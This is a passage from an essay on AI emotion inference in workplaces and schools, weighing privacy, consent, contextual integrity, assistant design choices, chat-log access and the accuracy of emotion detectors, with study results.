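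People may also not know what they are agreeing to. Roemmich and colleagues point out that employers can run emotion software on data they already collect, without telling anyone. An employee could have accepted email monitoring years before software could infer mood from it. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that supported the California bill, argued that workers need more than the usual rights to know about their data, correct it and opt out, because their relationship with an employer differs from a customer's relationship with a business. Its statement appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis of the bill.

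The consent argument is not enough on its own, because people accept working hours, performance reviews and sometimes drug tests under the same pressure, and few would call all of these illegitimate. Opponents also need to show that employers have no good reason to know how staff feel. One interviewee, who worked in media services, said that if he was performing as his employer needed, it shouldn't matter whether he felt "bad, sad, good or happy". That seems right for most jobs. Nurses and receptionists are a harder case, because treating people kindly is part of their work. It is fair for an employer to assess how a nurse treats patients, but it can do so without estimating what the nurse feels.

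Unions offer a partial solution, since a union can refuse on behalf of everyone without exposing any individual. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) covers the 2025 agreement on AI between the Alliance of Health Care Unions and the health company Kaiser Permanente, California's largest private employer. The California Nurses Association's contract also requires Kaiser to notify the union of new technology, but the union says nurses sometimes receive no notice (The Markup, *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care*, 2026). Pupils don't usually have a union. Parents or a school board could negotiate for them, but then adults would be consenting to the monitoring of children.

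### What workers say about being monitored

Many jobs require emotional labour, which means managing the feelings one shows as part of the work, as when a flight attendant smiles at a rude passenger. Emotional labour existed long before software could monitor it, but the interviews suggest that software makes the demand more constant. A customer service representative said that the system prompted her to smile more when she did not seem "perky enough" on a call. She found being monitored exhausting.

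The monitored teacher controlled her face and lowered her voice so that the software wouldn't register stress. Her employer expected this, but it also kept her real feelings private. Roemmich and colleagues argue that emotion inference threatens this privacy because it tries to detect the feelings people hide.

If staff act for the camera, the detector increasingly measures acting, which makes it less useful to the employer as well. According to an article from the University of Michigan School of Information, workers say that trying to get a favourable reading from the system makes them anxious and distracted, and that their work suffers. Interviewees also described a loss of trust. At the call centre with the webcams, staff complained about the monitoring only in person, so that no system would record what they said.

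The researchers took some care not to prompt these complaints. They recruited people who knew about workplace monitoring in general, and avoided words such as "AI" and "surveillance" unless the interviewee used them first. Still, 15 interviews can show what kinds of harm occur but not how often. Most of the monitored workers also had public-facing jobs, in which employers already expect emotional labour.

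A larger study by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, analysed written answers from 395 US adults. Participants first rated 28 scenarios in which an employer detected their emotions, either from their speech and writing or from their face, for a purpose that people might welcome, such as diagnosing mental illness earlier. They then described any benefits and concerns. About 32% saw no benefit to themselves. The table gives the share who raised some of the other points.

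| Point raised | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Employers could recognise health conditions and offer support | 30.6% |
| Software could detect health conditions early | 15.9% |
| Employers could manage workload and performance better | 15.4% |
| Employees would lose privacy | 50.9% |
| Employers could make unjust decisions about jobs, pay or benefits | 33.4% |
| Employees' emotions are irrelevant to the employer | 20% |

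These figures are not estimates for the whole US population, because the researchers added 106 people of colour, gender minorities and people with experience of mental illness. Most participants were also imagining the technology, not describing experience of it. But the scenarios emphasised benefits and mentioned no risks, so the survey's wording is less likely to explain the concerns.

Many of the benefits participants hoped for depended on how employers behaved. One participant saw a benefit if employers were "fair and understanding" about mental health. Another doubted that workers could rely on this and called their consent "largely illusory" because employers already have so much control. Corvite and colleagues conclude that some of the harms would remain even if developers fixed the software's errors and biases.

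The researchers also warn that their findings may not apply to education, though they cite earlier research in which students had privacy concerns about emotion inference. Students have some of the same reasons as workers to hide their feelings. If a teacher's dashboard shows who looks bored, students have a reason to look interested, and the effort may distract them from the lesson. Students who know that looking confused triggers an alert may hide their confusion, even though confusion can help them learn and the teacher may need to know about it.

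### Systems in use

In summer 2024 Kaiser began testing software that rated empathy and tone of voice on calls between patients and advice nurses. Nurses petitioned for more transparency and respect for their professional judgement, and the test ended that November, though union representatives heard that managers might bring it back. One nurse told The Markup that the software "would grade us wrong all the time". Kaiser declined to answer questions about the tool, so it is unclear who received the scores or whether patients knew about them. Nurses understood that the software was meant to evaluate their calls, and they already received monthly performance scores.

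*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Nicolle Pillion, who answers patient calls at Kaiser, said she had struggled with technology designed to score her empathy because of her hoarse voice. Hoarseness doesn't indicate whether someone cares about a patient. If the software misreads a lasting feature of someone's voice, it may mark that person down on every call, so the errors won't average out. Debru Carthan, a Kaiser radiologist and union member, had a similar worry about nurses from different cultures.

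Accurate scores can also change behaviour for the worse. Another Kaiser nurse, fearing that a long call would lower her performance score, stopped herself from comforting an elderly woman who had just received a terminal cancer diagnosis. The nurse was worried about the call's length rather than its emotional tone, and Kaiser denies using average call length to assess staff. But a nurse whose employer scores empathy might similarly focus on sounding empathetic to the software, even when a patient would prefer a plain answer.

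Fast-food chains are also starting to use AI to evaluate how staff treat customers, according to QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026). Burger King has announced Patty, an assistant that employees hear through their headsets. HR Dive, citing the Associated Press, reports that Patty can identify when employees use phrases associated with friendliness. On this description, Patty detects words and doesn't infer feelings, so a furious cashier can be counted as friendly by saying the right phrase. It is less intrusive than the Kaiser tool, but it still monitors emotional labour.

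Burger King told the Associated Press that it intended Patty for coaching rather than tracking individuals. Managers may still see a score for each restaurant, which is not very anonymous when three people are on shift. Coaching can also turn into tracking, because software that counts its prompts can easily rank the workers who receive them. The California union federation, in a letter quoted in the committee's analysis, describes a Verint system that monitored call-centre workers for MetLife and Humana to check that they sounded happy and receptive, and gave supervisors a report on which workers had received the most suggestions.

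Other employers look for emotion in workplace messages using sentiment analysis, which estimates whether a piece of text is positive or negative. Green (2026) explains in *Employee listening* that analysing email or messages on the chat platform Slack can show that a team's tone has worsened, but not whether workload, a manager or a reorganisation is responsible. Anna Tavis, a professor of human capital management at New York University, told Green that she expects managers to have something like a data dashboard of their whole team when they meet staff.

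Some tools go beyond team averages and flag individuals. The committee's analysis describes Teramind, monitoring software that lets employers set thresholds for alerts about "toxic" tone or language. Employers also decide how to respond when someone crosses a threshold, so employees have to ask their employer what would happen to them.

A lawsuit against Meta illustrates why people worry about this data even when its official purpose is harmless. Twenty-six employees allege that the company scored their productivity from their keystrokes, screen content, messages and email, then used the scores to choose whom to lay off, according to Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026). The allegations concern productivity, not emotion, but an employer that stored mood scores could use them in the same way.

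### Replies to the argument

Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at the survey-software company Qualtrics, distinguishes "listening", which is disclosed and aggregated, from "monitoring", which is often secret and leads to punishment. A company that is listening might, for example, tell staff that it will extract general themes from the chat at a quarterly webinar. Aggregation avoids much of the problem, because a manager can't use an anonymous average to deny someone a promotion.

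Aggregation works less well for small teams, and it doesn't prevent an employer from acting against a whole group. The union federation's letter gives the example of Perceptyx, an employee-survey company that said it could create a "union vulnerability index" showing which groups of workers were most likely to unionise. Such an index wouldn't name anyone, but the more accurate it was, the more useful it would be to an employer trying to stop a union.

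Aggregate reporting also works only if the employer keeps to it. Granger says that employers can better predict who will perform, leave or give extra effort if they combine survey answers, comments and data on behaviour. He insists that they should be open about this and use the data to improve employees' experience. But predictions about who will leave are most useful when they identify individuals, so a company that starts with team averages will have a reason to start making predictions about individuals. Annette Bernhardt, who studies workplace technology at the University of California, Berkeley, says in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) that employers' electronic monitoring has had "literally no rules of the road". Without such rules, a new manager may drop a predecessor's promise to report only averages.

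Supporters also point to benefits for workers. The team leader who feared that software would misread her face thought it might prevent accidents by detecting fatigue near dangerous machinery. Business groups opposing the California bill listed tools that detect shouting, calls for help or unsafe driving. Oakland Privacy replied that other methods could do these jobs just as well. That is plausible in some cases, since an alarm can respond to a scream without monitoring anyone's mood all day. Oakland Privacy's claim is less certain for fatigue, because a tired driver may not notice it or may be under pressure to hide it.

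Other benefits don't require the employer to know anything. One of Corvite and colleagues' participants wanted software that would detect a relapse of obsessive-compulsive disorder before they noticed it themselves, so that they could act early. Such a system could alert the participant without informing the employer. The employer also wouldn't need to know when a system warns an employee that they are becoming overworked, at least until the employee decides to ask for a lighter workload.

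Another argument for emotion inference is that managers and teachers already judge people's feelings, often badly. About 3% of participants in the survey thought that software might reduce bias, and it might, if developers could make it work equally well for everyone. But software can check every call and keep the result, while a manager notices a frown occasionally and may soon forget it. Replacing a biased manager with a fairer detector would therefore reduce bias but greatly increase how much the company knows about its employees' feelings.

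### How far the argument applies to a private tutor or assistant

The Kaiser and Verint tools assessed workers for the organisation, whereas Affective AutoTutor inferred a student's boredom in order to change what it told that student. Much of the case against emotion inference is weaker if a school's tutor responds to "I'm just stupid" with encouragement and a smaller first step, and nobody else can see the message or what the tutor inferred from it.

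The tutor can still make errors, but they usually do less harm. If it wrongly infers that the pupil is discouraged, it makes an odd remark, which the pupil can correct or ignore. Repeated errors are more serious. A voice tutor that always classifies a hoarse pupil as bored would teach that pupil worse all year, even if it never shared the inference with the school.

A school can use a correct inference about a pupil's emotional state against the pupil only if it can obtain the inference or work it out later from saved chats. An employee who tells the company's assistant "I can't take much more" faces the same risk if a manager can open the chat log, because the conversation stays private only as long as the manager chooses not to read it.

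Consent remains a problem, though less so when the assistant responds only to what the person has chosen to write. Pupils don't choose their teachers either, and few people object when a teacher responds to a pupil who says they are fed up. Cameras and microphones, by contrast, collect evidence that the user may not have meant to give. One social worker told Roemmich and colleagues that she didn't mind if her employer asked how she felt and she chose to answer, but she objected to software that inferred her feelings from her body or from how she wrote. Some people would object to this even if no manager saw the result.

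How much emotional labour users perform depends on who they think is watching. An employee can't easily tell a private assistant from one that reports to human resources, since both may look the same on the screen. Employees who suspect that the assistant reports on them will complain politely or not at all, and the assistant will lose the information it needed to help. A developer would therefore have to keep the assistant private and convince employees that it is, which is difficult when the employer can change the settings later.

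An employer can also misuse emotion inference without receiving any report of what the assistant infers. It could set up the assistant to soothe employees who complain about their workload, or to encourage them to stay late when they seem willing. The employee with the five o'clock deadline might feel better and keep working, when a colleague would have told them to ask for an extension. Keeping the inference private would not protect that employee, because the employer would already have decided how the assistant uses it.

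## The case for responding to emotion without recording or reporting it

A middle position would let an assistant notice that someone sounds discouraged and change its reply, but only to help with what the person is doing at that moment. Nobody could store the inference or share it with the deployer. An employer could not have its assistant soothe staff into working late, because that would serve the employer's aims instead of the user's, and it could not use mood scores in performance reviews. The rules could include an exception for when a user may be in danger.

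### Information that stays in its setting

Supporters of this position can draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. In her account, privacy requires that information flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone gave it, not that it stay secret. Section 6.6.3 of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, "Privacy", gives the example of patients who don't mind their doctor sharing health records with another doctor but would object if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company.

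Under the theory, judging a flow of information requires considering who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it moves. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, argue that AI makes it necessary to consider all five. Rules that protect only "sensitive" data become weak if software can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data, although they also think that people exaggerate how much AI can infer.

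When the pupil writes "I'm just stupid" to a tutor, the recipient is the tutor, and the terms are that the message is used to help with algebra. If the school's software forwards "low confidence" to the person who assigns maths groups, both the recipient and the terms have changed. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), which applies the theory to AI memory, calls this contextual migration. On this analysis, the tutor did nothing wrong by noticing the pupil's discouragement, and the harm began when the software forwarded it. Prohibitionists would not have allowed the tutor to infer the discouragement at all.

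*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee who asks for help with a sick-leave note and mentions that she can still send a client some work tonight. Software infers that she may feel pressure to work while ill. The assistant could use this inference to suggest a firmer note, but her manager could use it to ask for more work.

*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, which criticizes the theory of contextual integrity, calls it perhaps the dominant privacy theory among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. But US state privacy laws still rely mostly on telling people about data use and letting them choose, which works badly for pupils and employees who can't easily refuse.

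The theory is less helpful where people disagree about the norms, as they do with workplace assistants because these are still new. An employer could argue that staff expect monitoring on a work tool. But Nissenbaum doesn't treat expectations as final. In a passage from her book that Internet2 reproduces, she also weighs norms against the "values, ends, and purposes" they serve. This counts fairly clearly against a tutor reporting confusion to the school, because pupils who hide their confusion from the school also hide it from the tutor, which then teaches them less well. An employer who thinks a workplace assistant exists partly to manage staff would probably not accept the same argument.

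### Why not make the assistant ignore tone?

A language model's sensitivity to emotion is hard to separate from its ability to read. Reichman and colleagues found that emotional information was spread across a model's layers, and *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* reports that this information became easier to extract after fine-tuning, a later stage of training on examples. Reichman and colleagues could also change the emotion a model perceived while preserving the meaning of the text, so it may be possible to make a model less sensitive to emotion. But a tutor that read "I've tried this five times, I'm just stupid" as a neutral remark would miss information that a good teacher would use.

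Using another program to strip the emotion from messages before the model sees them would also be unreliable, because the remaining facts often imply the feeling. Five failed attempts and a five o'clock deadline suggest frustration even in neutral wording. Setting rules for what the assistant does after it has read the message is more practical, and developers have at least three ways to do this.

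### Answering only expressed emotion

The simplest design gives the assistant the user's words but no webcam feed, typing speed or record of pauses. If the message expresses a feeling, the assistant can acknowledge it and adjust the pace or length of its reply. Otherwise it answers the question without mentioning the user's mood. It stores no emotion label, so only the conversation remains afterwards.

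A tutor with this design would respond to the emotion in "I'm just stupid", but not to emotion inferred from a four-minute pause before a pupil types "ok". Contextual integrity supports this distinction because the pupil chose to send the words but may not know that a pause can reveal anything. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, notes that raw data with no apparent meaning, such as GPS coordinates, can fall outside privacy norms entirely. Pauses and clicks are similar, since few people have any expectation about where this data should go.

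The assistant also has to recognise whose feeling it is reading. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, software drew conclusions about one participant from a job description they had pasted in, and inferred from a brainstorming session for a course that another was interested in acting. Similarly, an employee who pastes in a furious customer's email may not be furious, and a pupil who writes a sad story for English class may not be sad.

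This design gives less help to people who keep their feelings to themselves. The boundary between emotions a user shows and emotions an assistant infers is also vague, particularly for voice. Someone who is shouting plainly shows anger, but a voice assistant that responds to volume will soon be interpreting sighs too. A cautious developer could have the assistant consider only the user's words.

### Asking instead of guessing

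An assistant can often avoid inferring an emotion by asking what the user wants. It responds to something visible in the work, such as a third wrong answer or a rephrased question, by offering a choice of actions, such as "Do you want a hint or a break?" It does what the user chooses and discards the reply when the task ends. "You seem frustrated, are you all right?" is a worse question for routine use because it starts with a guess that the user has to confirm or deny.

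The assistant could make a similar offer to the employee with the five o'clock deadline: "Shall I finish the summary first, or draft a request for more time?" This helps whether the employee is panicking or just busy. The employer may not like the second option, so offering it is a reasonable sign that the assistant is working for the user.

Asking students directly can replace some voice analysis. ITSPOKE analyzed students' speech for uncertainty, but a text tutor could ask "How sure are you?" before marking an answer and explain further to students who are right but unsure.

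But frequent questions are annoying, and a pupil who always chooses the hint will miss the benefits of being confused, so the tutor should keep control of how much each hint reveals. Users could set a standing preference, such as a hint after two wrong answers, to avoid repeated questions, but the same setting might not suit every task. Monteiro and colleagues describe this trade-off for privacy settings and do not resolve it. Neither the Affective AutoTutor trial nor the ITSPOKE experiments compared an emotion detector with a tutor that simply asked, and a developer would need that comparison to justify the detector.

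### Letting users see and correct the user model

Teaching software often keeps an estimate of what a student knows, called a learner model. An open learner model shows the student this estimate, perhaps as a bar for each topic, and some systems let the student challenge it. A student who disagrees with a low bar for fractions might answer another question to show that it is too low. Bull and Kay (2008), cited in *TrueReason* (2025), connect these models with metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. A student who sees the software's estimate has a reason to compare it with their own.

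When a pupil denies being bored, the tutoring software should accept the correction, because no test can show that the pupil is wrong. Disagreements about what the pupil knows need a different rule, since another fractions question can show that the software was right about fractions.

A chatbot built on a language model may have no readable list of estimates about the user, so someone first has to find its user model. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this for the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They looked for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They did not look for emotion, but the method would be much the same.

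The researchers had language models write 13,900 conversations involving users with known attributes. After each conversation they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the model's internal activity at that point as a list of 5,120 numbers. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read this activity:

p = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the list of numbers and θ is a list of weights that the probe learns. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to get a score, which σ converts into a probability p between 0 and 1. On conversations kept out of training, the best probes were right 94–98% of the time, depending on the attribute.

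To change the user model, the researchers trained a second set of probes on the model's activity at the end of the user's message. Each probe's weights give a direction, such as one towards "older adult". Adding a multiple of that direction to the model's activity makes it respond as if the user were older. An AI judge correctly matched the replies to the settings for 93–100% of test questions. Some effects were unexpected. For example, when a user asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights, but with the user set to low socioeconomic status it claimed there were no direct flights.

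The dashboard displayed the four attributes beside the chat, each with a confidence percentage, and let users set an attribute and regenerate the answer. Nineteen people, mostly students or researchers, used it while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the displayed age, gender and education were right 78% of the time, well below the accuracy on artificial conversations. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

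Participants strongly wanted to see the user model (an average rating of 6.11 out of 7) and rated the controls 6.00, though five were uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred about them. Nearly half found biased replies by changing the settings, and one woman who got better answers as a "male" user said this made her sad. A man saw that the model had classed him as female, which explained why it kept suggesting dresses. The display accurately showed how the chatbot was treating him, so a dashboard can be useful even when the inference is mistaken.

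Chen and colleagues' approach would be harder to use for emotion. A user can correct their gender once, but would have to correct "frustrated" each time the model repeated the mistake. The emotion patterns that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude track whichever emotion is relevant in the text, so a probe might display the feelings of a character in a pupil's story instead of the pupil's own. A discouraged pupil might also take "low confidence: 82%" as confirmation of their doubts. It may be better to show what the assistant changed in response to the inference, for instance "I'm using smaller steps. Go back to normal?"

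Later displays have mostly covered the chatbot's own behaviour. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny (2025) built one for people designing a chatbot. They misjudged 11 of the 15 personality traits that the study could analyse, and the display increased their trust. More trust is welcome only if the display is honest, and *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) warns that a provider could mislead users by, for example, understating the chatbot's sycophancy.

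Monteiro and colleagues used software to draw conclusions about 18 people from their ChatGPT histories, linked each conclusion to the messages behind it, and collected ratings of 215 conclusions. Comfort averaged about 4 out of 5, but 14 participants were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for conclusions that people found both intrusive and surprising. Even among the 166 accurate conclusions, participants thought 23 weren't worth the system having. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work didn't want it to remember "any sort of emotional things".

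Participants wanted to correct wrong conclusions about themselves, restrict who could use accurate ones, and let temporary ones expire. Expiry suits emotions best, because a label like "frustrated" may be out of date within ten minutes. Participants were comfortable with the chatbot company using the conclusions (3.75 out of 5) but much less comfortable with advertisers using them (2.58). The study didn't ask about employers or schools.

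### Memory and access to chat logs

Prohibitionists can object that a deployer may break a promise not to store or report emotions, or change it once people rely on it. The documentation for current products gives this objection considerable support.

Many assistants now have a memory that carries details from one conversation to the next. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data. Users had requested only 4% of the entries, judging by words such as "remember" and "store". About 52% contained psychological information, a broad category that includes goals and beliefs as well as emotions. One entry recorded a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. An assistant can therefore store an inference about a user's emotions even if no one has built an emotion detector.

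Users have some control over what an assistant remembers, but may have less than they would expect from the menus. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary that users can review may omit things ChatGPT remembers, and choosing "Don't mention this again" doesn't delete the source. Deleting a chat may also leave behind a memory saved from it.

At work, the employer may also have access. Microsoft stores the memories of its workplace assistant, 365 Copilot, including details inferred from chats, in a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox. Administrators can search and delete these entries but can't restrict what kinds of information Copilot saves, so an employer that wanted to exclude emotions would have to turn memory off.

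Turning memory off still leaves the conversations on record. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* warns users of work and school accounts that administrators may be able to access, export and retain their prompts and chat history. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* says that the broadest access requires a workspace owner's approval, that the logs last 30 days unless the organisation downloads them, and that locking a chat with a PIN doesn't exclude it.

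Temporary chats offer less privacy from an employer than their name implies. They don't create memories in ChatGPT, but OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* states that eligible enterprise customers can retrieve them for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, an organisation's exports include incognito Claude chats. Administrators can find temporary Microsoft Copilot chats the same way as normal ones. If an employee writes "I can't take much more" in a temporary chat, the company can still retrieve the message even though the assistant won't remember it.

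Even if the assistant never saves an inference, anyone who has the logs can make it again. *ProfiLLM* (2025) presents a method for profiling chatbot users from their prompts alone. The rules can also change after people have written their messages. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) listed a feature in development that would preserve old versions of Copilot's memories for investigations. OpenAI notes that an organisation may later take control of an account someone manages personally, which would give the administrator access to the account's data.

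Organisations have good reasons to keep some logs, such as lawsuits and security breaches, so they are unlikely to give up access completely. An organisation that takes the middle view seriously could turn memory off, delete logs early, let only named investigators read them and forbid emotion analysis of the logs. OpenAI lets owners of a ChatGPT Business workspace disable memory for everyone, which deletes the members' saved memories. Without such measures, the claim that emotional inferences don't reach the employer is only narrowly true, because the employer can still read the messages the inferences came from. Outsiders could check whether an organisation keeps its promise, but users also need to know before they type that someone may read the chat.

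However, the objection is not a reason to ban the assistant's response, because "I can't take much more" would still be in the log if the assistant ignored it. A rule against employers analysing emotions in those logs would protect the employee more, and both prohibitionists and supporters of the middle view can back it.

### What a tutor loses by forgetting

Tutoring researchers might object that a tutor that keeps no record of emotions will miss patterns across sessions. A pupil who gets discouraged whenever fractions come up may need different teaching, and no single session would reveal this. San Pedro and colleagues predicted college enrolment from years of tutoring logs, which suggests that long-term emotional patterns can contain useful information.

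A tutor can store much of what it needs without recording the emotion. "Has stopped at the common-denominator step in three sessions" is more useful for planning a lesson than "frustrated by fractions", and the pupil can check it. The tutor can also record that worked examples helped. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* that language models alone are not enough for responsible tutoring of schoolchildren. If a tutor needs a separate record of what a pupil knows, its designers can leave feelings out of that record.

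Stored emotions can also mislead. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants complained that ChatGPT treated something mentioned once as "a large core memory". A memory experiment in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) used a rule to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. The paper compares this to how real products favour keeping entries. Under that rule, "gets discouraged by algebra" could stay on record through a month of cheerful lessons, because pupils rarely announce that they are no longer discouraged. The tutor might then keep offering easier steps to a pupil who no longer needs them.

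Some information would still be lost. A record of skills shows little about a pupil who gets good marks but dreads every test, and a gradual loss of motivation may show in a pupil's tone before it affects the work. The pupil could choose to save a note such as "timed quizzes make me panic" and delete it later. This would keep the most useful information while leaving the decision to the pupil. On current school and workplace accounts, though, an administrator may also be able to read the note.

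## How accurately emotion can be inferred

Researchers cannot directly measure what a pupil feels, so they test emotion detectors against the pupil's own report, a trained observer's judgement in the classroom, or labels that other people assign after reading the pupil's messages. Pupils may answer carelessly or hide a feeling, and observers and readers can judge only what the pupil shows. A detector's reported accuracy depends heavily on which of these measures its developers chose.

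### One model, two scores

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, measured how much this choice matters. They trained models on podcasts that listeners had rated for valence (how negative or positive the speaker seemed) and activation (how calm or excited). They tested the models on 273 monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings right after talking. The table shows how well the predictions agreed with each set of ratings. A score of 1 means identical ratings and 0 means no agreement. The score also falls if a model consistently rates too high or too low.

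| What the model predicted | Agreement with listeners | Agreement with the speakers themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, from the sound | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Valence, from the words | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The audio model had learned to rate excitement roughly as listeners do, but its ratings barely predicted how excited the speakers felt. More labels from listeners would not have fixed this, because the listeners didn't agree with the speakers either (−0.04 for activation and 0.30 for valence). The comparison is slightly unfair because speakers rated whole monologues of about two minutes, while listeners rated clips of about 12 seconds. However, averaging the model's predictions over each monologue still left its agreement with speakers on activation near zero.

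Listeners and speakers agreed much better on acted conversations, at 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. Those speakers had rated themselves later, while watching their own recordings, which put them in much the same position as an observer. "Self-report" can therefore mean either people's ratings of their feelings at the time or their later ratings of themselves on a recording.

Predictions of valence were most accurate when people talked about something that mattered to them. One language model's agreement reached 0.8 on the monologues with the most personal content and was close to zero on those with the least. The same model also rated how personal each monologue was, so the exact figures need checking. If the pattern holds, a tutor can infer emotion more reliably from "I'm just stupid" than from a routine question about brackets.

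Politeness can hide a feeling. An employee who writes "Could you check the table again?" may be on the third attempt and furious. In the customer-service chats studied in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), outside readers sometimes labelled a message neutral when its writer had reported being annoyed.

### What a face shows

People do well on standard tests of reading faces, but these tests use posed expressions, and a pupil in front of a webcam isn't posing. According to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*, adults correctly name about 80% of the expressions in a widely used set of photographs. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which the psychologist Paul Ekman asked people to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised the expressions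 with high accuracy. Many researchers concluded from such results that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise have universal facial signals.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on those six emotions, including studies of adults in different cultures, young children and people blind from birth. They checked for reliability (whether angry people usually scowl) and specificity (whether people who scowl are usually angry), and whether the results held across situations and cultures. They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance, but concluded that facial movements are not reliable or specific enough to diagnose anyone's emotional state. People also scowl when they are confused or concentrating, so a pupil who is working well with a maths tutor may scowl for much of the lesson.

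Psychologists who believe in basic emotions accept that expressions vary. Barrett and colleagues quote two of them, Keltner and Cordaro, as writing that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between facial movements and emotions. These psychologists still think each emotion has a core expression, which people exaggerate, suppress or adjust to local custom. They may be right, but their theory doesn't help a detector much, because the camera records the adjusted face.

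*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* criticizes most earlier work for using small samples and only six stereotyped expressions. It reports a large experiment in North America, Europe and Japan that recorded people's reactions to 2,185 evocative videos and found at least 21 kinds of emotional experience. Facial movements had largely the same meaning across cultures, and the expressions a video produced predicted its viewers' average experience very accurately.

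This is good evidence that faces carry information about emotion. But the accuracy applies to averages over many viewers, and the same experiment found that individuals varied a lot. A film studio could use such a method to find out whether a scene is funny, but a tutor needs to know how one particular pupil feels.

Later work by Barrett suggests the opposite. She and her colleagues studied photographs of professional actors, because amateurs asked to look sad tend to produce a stereotyped frown. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI* quotes her conclusion that the same facial configuration can express anger, happiness or something else, depending on the context. In *Context Reconsidered*, she gives the example of a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams, whose expression viewers interpret differently once they learn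 that she has just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open. A tutoring assistant has some context of this kind, since it can see the pupil's work.

### Detectors built from classroom observation

Developers of older tutoring systems avoided some of these problems by training detectors, such as those for ASSISTments, on observers' notes from real lessons and the matching click logs. Vanacore and colleagues see this as an advantage over language models, whose training data contains no such observations. They describe the detectors' accuracy as respectable, which here means that the detectors often agreed with an observer. If an observer mistakes quiet concentration for boredom, the detector will learn to make the same mistake.

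The percentage of correct labels can also mislead. If pupils are frustrated 9% of the time, software that never reports frustration is right 91% of the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two people who agree on 60% of messages, when chance alone would give 33%, have a kappa of 0.40. Kar and colleagues' annotators had the same kappa when they first labelled students' messages for MathBuddy, and they then settled their disagreements by discussion. The best text classifier trained for MathBuddy was right 61.8% of the time. A better classifier would help only up to a point, because people often disagree about the right label.

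### Emotion in conversations with an AI tutor

One of the largest studies of emotion in AI tutoring has no human labels. *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student–AI Tutor Dialogues* (Zhang, Alghowinem and Breazeal, 2025) analysed 16,986 turns between 261 undergraduates and PyTutor, a programming tutor that gives hints instead of complete solutions. The students attended three US institutions, including a community college.

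Three language models (versions of Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude) each listed up to five emotions for every turn, in order of prominence. They also rated valence, arousal (much the same as activation) and how much the turn helped learning, from 1 to 9. The researchers combined the results in three steps:

1. Within each model, they gave more weight to ratings for emotions higher on its list. With five emotions, the weights ran from 5/15 down to 1/15.
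2. They averaged the three models' ratings.
3. They labelled the turn with the emotion that the most models had listed. Ties went to the more positive option, then to alphabetical order.

About half of the turns came from students, and the models labelled 45.8% of these neutral, 22% confused, 16% curious, 9% frustrated and only 0.4% anxious. When a student's turn fell in the most negative third of the valence scale, their next turn was outside it 51% of the time, often in the most positive third. If these estimates are right, a tutor that responds to every negative message will often respond to a feeling that would have passed anyway.

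Nobody checked the labels against students' own reports or a human reader's judgement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, without human labels, they can't tell how faithfully the results reflect what students felt. Yet they write in the abstract that students "typically report mildly positive affect", although the models inferred these feelings and the students did not report them. Even the models' ratings hardly support "mildly positive", since the median valence was 5, the midpoint, and the middle half of the ratings ran from 4 to 5. The rule for ties may also have made frustration look rarer than it was.

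Using three models protects against errors that only one of them makes, but not against errors they share. *The BamNLP Emotion Hub* (2026) compared many emotion models on texts unlike their training data. Models trained on different datasets barely agreed (a median of 0.07), whereas large language models agreed with each other much more (0.49). The paper warns that models can agree and still be wrong. The PyTutor finding that confusion is more common than frustration is probably right, because studies of the older AutoTutor found the same order using different methods. PyTutor's exact percentages are much less reliable.

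After the session in which the MathBuddy tutor responded to emotion, each of the 30 participants reviewed the conversation and corrected the system's emotion labels. The system's labels, based on both text and face, matched the participants' own 60% of the time.

| Label | Precision: how often the label was right | Recall: how much of that emotion the system caught |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.57 | 0.98 |
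| Neutral | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Positive | 0.79 | 0.41 |

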